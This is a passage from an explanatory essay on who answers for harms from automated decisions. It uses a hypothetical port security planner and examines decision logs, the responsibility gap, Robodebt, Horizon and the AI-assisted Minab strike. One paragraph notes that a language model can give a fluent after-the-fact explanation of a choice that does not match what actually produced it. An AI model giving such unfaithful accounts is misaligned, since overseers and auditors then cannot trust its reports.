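| Inputs | Drone video from 02:13:05 to 02:13:40; list of contractors on site, last updated at 18:00 | Did the planner know that the electrician had signed in at 21:30? |
| Software version | Detection software 4.2, which the supplier installed two days earlier | Would the previous version have made the same mistake? |
| Objective | A break-in counts as 10 in Zone A and 5 in Zone B; a wrong action costs as much as 20 reviews | How much weight did the port give to stopping an innocent person? |
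| Escalation threshold | 0.80; the operations manager lowered it from 0.95 at 23:40 because of a queue | Should a reviewer have seen the case first? |
| Options rejected | Keep the drone overhead for two more minutes | Was a gentler response available? |
| Confidence | 88% | Does the planner overstate its chance of being right? |
| Person asked | No reviewer; the planner sent the officer directly | Could anyone else have objected? |
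| Information shown | The words "Intruder in Zone A", with no picture or confidence figure | Did the officer have a reason for doubt? |
| Time available | 70 seconds from the message to the encounter | Could the officer have called the gatehouse first? |
| Action taken | The officer handcuffed the electrician for 20 minutes, until the gatehouse confirmed the pass | Did the officer use more force than necessary? |

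The full record shows that several people contributed to the mistake. Someone let the contractor list go eight hours without an update, a manager lowered the threshold, and whoever designed the message left out the picture. The officer may have been wrong to use handcuffs even given the information available at the time. But if the port had kept a record of only the planner's confidence and the officer's action, the officer would look like the only person at fault.

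At the original threshold of 0.95, the planner would have had to refer the decision to a reviewer. The record can't prove that the reviewer would have caught the mistake, since the pipe might have fooled a person too. An auditor also can't tell from one confidence figure whether the planner is overconfident, which would take hundreds of these records.

### Keeping the record honest

The port also needs to record decisions to do nothing. If the planner dismisses an alert and a burglar gets in, there may be no officer or reviewer to question. Each change to a setting needs a separate entry with the name of the person who made it, the reason and the approval.

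Language models are harder to document. The same model can produce different plans from the same input, and a supplier may retire a version before a case reaches court. The port should therefore keep the exact text of each input and output. A model can also generate a fluent explanation of its choice afterwards, but the explanation may not match what produced the choice.

These records are a form of surveillance, because they include pictures of everyone who walks past the fence. The port could delete routine records after a few weeks and keep others for much longer if an officer stops someone or a person complains. The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, once its duties for those systems apply. That is too short for many disputes. In England, for example, people generally have six years to sue for false imprisonment.

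An outside body should receive a copy of the decision records each night, or at least a digital fingerprint of each record. The fingerprint would no longer match if anyone edited the original. Without this safeguard, the managers whose decisions are in question could change the evidence undetected.

### Can a machine's decision be nobody's fault?

Some philosophers argue that even a perfect record could leave nobody to blame. Andreas Matthias made the argument in *The Responsibility Gap*, published in 2004. In outline, it goes like this:

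1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know enough about its behaviour and control it.
2. The makers and operators of a machine that keeps learning can't fully predict what it will do.
3. They therefore lack the necessary control over some of its actions.
4. The machine can't take responsibility itself, so nobody is responsible for those actions.

In *Killer Robots*, published in 2007, Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war. Sparrow assumes that fighting justly requires someone to be answerable for each death. The programmer did not choose the target and may have warned the army that the weapon could choose wrongly. The commander sent the weapon into battle but did not choose the target either. Punishing the weapon would be meaningless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use weapons with this much autonomy.

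People can be responsible for a harm without predicting the particular case. Someone who lets a dangerous dog run loose near a playground is to blame if it bites a child, even if they didn't know which child it would bite. The port's manager is in a similar position. When the threshold fell to 0.80, the planner made about 18 extra mistakes on a busy night. A manager who knew this and lowered the threshold anyway accepted those mistakes, even without knowing that one would involve an electrician.

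This reply is much weaker if nobody could reasonably have foreseen the failure. If the port tested its planner thoroughly, staffed the control room well and still had a freak accident, perhaps nobody deserves blame, as when a careful surgeon's patient dies. A port that skipped the tests can't use ignorance as an excuse. Even if nobody is to blame, the port can still have a duty to explain what happened, pay compensation and fix the fault.

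The responsibility gap therefore seems real but fairly narrow for planners whose error rates an agency can measure. It could widen as software reaches its goals in ways nobody thought to test.

### Blaming the nearest person

Institutions can also make the opposite mistake of blaming someone who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

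A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, partly fits this description. An Uber test car was driving itself when it killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing how it classified her. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

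Vasquez was still partly at fault, even if she took more than her share of the blame. Federal investigators concluded that the probable cause of the crash was that she had been looking at her phone, and that Uber's poor safety culture contributed.

The port's officer risks the same treatment. A fair investigation would ask what the officer, the manager and the supplier could each have changed, what they knew and how long they had, even though the manager and the supplier were probably asleep at 02:13. These questions also make it harder for an officer to use the planner as an excuse for unnecessary force.

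### One rule behind thousands of decisions

Concentrating authority makes it easier in some ways to record decisions and assign responsibility. In a large organisation, so many people may contribute to a decision that none of them seems responsible, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. With one planner, there are fewer people to trace and there may be one log instead of five.

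But one setting can also affect thousands of decisions. Over 30 busy nights, the 0.80 threshold would let 5,280 more decisions go without review and account for about 530 mistakes. Someone who investigated each mistake separately could see hundreds of small lapses and miss the choice of threshold they had in common. Investigators should therefore also group mistakes by software version and setting.

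Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm a single rule can do. From 2015, the government used software to look for welfare recipients who had under-reported their income. The software averaged a person's annual income from tax records over 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on what the person had earned in each fortnight.

A casual worker might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits, correctly reporting no income. The year's A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so Robodebt's software would flag A$1,000 as apparently unreported income for every fortnight on benefits. Officials had previously checked such mismatches by hand, but under Robodebt recipients had to prove the calculation wrong, sometimes with payslips from years before.

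Some recipients won their appeals. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, but it kept using the method for everyone else. His rulings were private, so most other recipients never learned of them. The government conceded in court only in November 2019 that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. By then it had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

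An Australian royal commission reported in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had advised before the scheme started that averaging was unlawful. The software followed the rule it was given, so better code would not have fixed the problem. The commission recommended that a public body audit automated decisions, and that agencies let independent experts examine the rules behind them.

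Punishing individuals has been slower. In 2024, Australia's public service commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct, but it could not sanction those who had left. A single rule was easy to trace once an inquiry could demand documents. Until then, a recipient could win an appeal without changing anything for other recipients.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

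In Britain, the Post Office's Horizon scandal shows what can happen when only one side has the logs. Horizon was a Fujitsu accounting system that the Post Office introduced in 1999. When it showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmaster who ran the branch. Over the next 16 years, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in branches, mostly after prosecutions by the Post Office itself.

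In 2019 the High Court found that software errors could cause these shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could alter a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. This closely fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because the sub-postmasters' contracts made them answer for losses reported by a system they couldn't inspect.

Detailed transaction logs existed, but the Post Office had to request them from Fujitsu, and their contract allowed only a limited number of requests a year before Fujitsu charged extra. In many cases the Post Office never obtained the logs. Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster in Surrey, asked for more Horizon evidence before her trial. In 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

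The law of evidence made these cases harder to fight. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament dropped that requirement, partly because it was burdensome when nobody doubted the computer. Courts now presume that a computer was working unless there is evidence that it was not. This presumption is sensible for a supermarket till, but to rebut it, a defendant like Misra needs evidence that the other side holds.

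In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption, which still applied then but may have changed since. The ministry distinguished evidence that software generates from material that a device merely records, such as photographs. At the port, the planner's estimate that someone was 88% likely to be an intruder would count as software-generated evidence, while the drone's video would count as a recording. One promising reform would require anyone relying on software evidence to disclose the software's known faults and recent changes.

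The 2024 Act of Parliament that quashed hundreds of Horizon convictions did not cover prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions. The department had prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters for benefit fraud, and in July 2026 critics were still complaining that it was reviewing those cases too slowly, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026) links to a public dashboard of the inquiry's recommendations. Any agency whose planner has had problems could publish a similar dashboard to make it harder to quietly drop a promise.

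### Who answers for Maven?

In a BBC interview that MyJoyOnline republished, Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir in the UK and Europe, said that military customers are responsible for how they use the company's technology.

Mosley is largely right about the decision to strike. Commanders choose the targets, and they have classified intelligence that a supplier may never see. But a supplier also makes choices that affect what a commander notices, such as whether the screen shows the age of a photograph. If Palantir knew that a default setting misled its users and didn't tell them, the commander's approval of the strike shouldn't excuse the company.

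The strike on the girls' school in Minab shows how responsibility can be left unassigned between a military and its software supplier. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, says an intelligence analyst had noticed by 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated information, while a Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence. If both accounts are accurate, the staff were relying on a check that the supplier did not consider its job. A contract should state who is responsible for checking the age of the data.

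The official findings published so far establish very little about the software. *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require, and the Trump administration did not consider the report credible. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission's conclusion that the United States acted with "recklessness" and its reference to outdated intelligence and failures in target verification, but none of the quoted passages mentions software.

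According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), anonymous sources involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard site. They said Maven then recommended it, among other sites, for attack on the first day of the war, and that some staff trusted those recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that software ordered the strike.

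Other accounts disagree about how much warning people had. Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings in the target-development platform to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images.

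A reviewer who dismisses a warning is in a very different position from one who never received it. A record like the port's would show whether a warning appeared, who saw it, how long they had and what they did. It should also list the databases the planner didn't search. Otherwise, the analyst's note would be missing from the record too.

Commanders can be responsible even if they made an honest mistake about the target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Under international law, a country is also responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not any individual is guilty of a crime. The families could therefore hold the country responsible even if, by Sparrow's argument, none of the officers involved could be.

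Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software may be good at the tedious work of comparing thousands of satellite images. But someone still has to record what the new checks miss, or staff may rely on them in the same way.

### What a harmed person can do

The port's electrician has several possible remedies. The table compares them, though the details vary between countries.

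| Remedy | What it can achieve | Main weakness | How secrecy or a contract can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | An apology, a correction or disciplinary action, usually for free | The agency often investigates itself and may look only at the officer | The agency may not reveal that a planner sent the officer, or may not have the supplier's settings |
| Judicial review | A court can overturn an unlawful decision or policy | The deadline is short, usually three months in England, and judges rarely resolve disputed facts | The agency may withhold details of the policy on security grounds |
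| Damages | Money for the person harmed | Lawsuits are expensive, and immunities protect many defendants | A supplier may claim trade secrets, and a government may withhold evidence |
| Independent inspection | Can find patterns across thousands of decisions without waiting for a complaint | Inspectors usually can't award compensation | The logs may be classified, or the contract may let the supplier keep them |

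A complaint is the natural place to start if the electrician mainly wants an apology. Judicial review suits a challenge to the threshold itself, because a court could stop the port from using it on anyone. But the electrician would first have to find out about the threshold, and the three-month limit leaves little time if the port takes two months to answer a letter.

Damages depend heavily on who the defendant is. In the United States, qualified immunity protects police officers from federal damages claims unless they violated a clearly established right, and there are few earlier cases about planners that could establish such a right. A city doesn't have this immunity, but it is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation. An escalation threshold that a senior official approved might count as a policy, which is another reason to record who approved it.

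Military suppliers have a separate defence. In 1983 David Boyle, a US Marine helicopter pilot, drowned after a crash because he couldn't get out of the aircraft. His father sued the manufacturer, blaming an escape hatch that opened outwards against the water pressure. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that a contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that only the contractor knew about. A supplier of planning software could try the same defence, but it would be weaker for a default setting that the government never examined.

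The families in Minab have even fewer options in American courts. The federal law that lets people sue the government for negligence excludes claims that arise in a foreign country or from combat in wartime. The Pentagon can make voluntary payments to civilians, but it does so without admitting fault or giving anyone access to the evidence.

Secrecy can defeat a lawsuit even when the law allows the claim. After a US bomber crashed in 1948, the widows of three civilians on board sought the accident report for their lawsuit. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the government withhold the report to protect military secrets, without a judge reading it. The report became public decades later and described maintenance failures, with little about the secret equipment. Some military information needs protection, but a judge can read a document in private before deciding whether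 the government may withhold it.

Courts can also protect trade secrets while letting experts examine the code. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered the developer of a DNA-analysis program to show its source code to a murder defendant's experts, but kept the code confidential. The same arrangement could let the electrician's expert examine a planner without giving its code to a competitor.

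Independent inspectors are probably best placed to find a bad setting, because they can compare thousands of records and don't need each victim to hire a lawyer. An education inspector general could reconstruct the events at Kenwood High School this way. Inspectors with security clearance could read military logs without publishing them.

Their weakness is that a government can remove them or withhold their findings. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration fired inspectors general and in 2025 ended a Pentagon programme to reduce civilian harm. According to Bloomberg's sources, civilian-harm specialists did not assess the Minab site before the strike, partly because of staff cuts.

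Investigators submitted their Minab findings to Central Command in April, according to KEYT. An official attributed the later delay to the number of possible missteps, some years old. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By 23 October the Pentagon had still not published them, and according to Bloomberg, senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. In mid-November, Amann and Dannenbaum were still assessing the strike's legality from the available evidence (2026, *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*).

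A public body can prevent some of these problems through the contract it signs when it buys a planner. The contract should give it ownership of the logs and require the supplier to keep old software versions, disclose known faults, and let courts and inspectors examine the system. The supplier should not charge extra per request for any of this. The public body should also tell people like the electrician, without being asked, that a planner was involved, and give them a reference number for the record.
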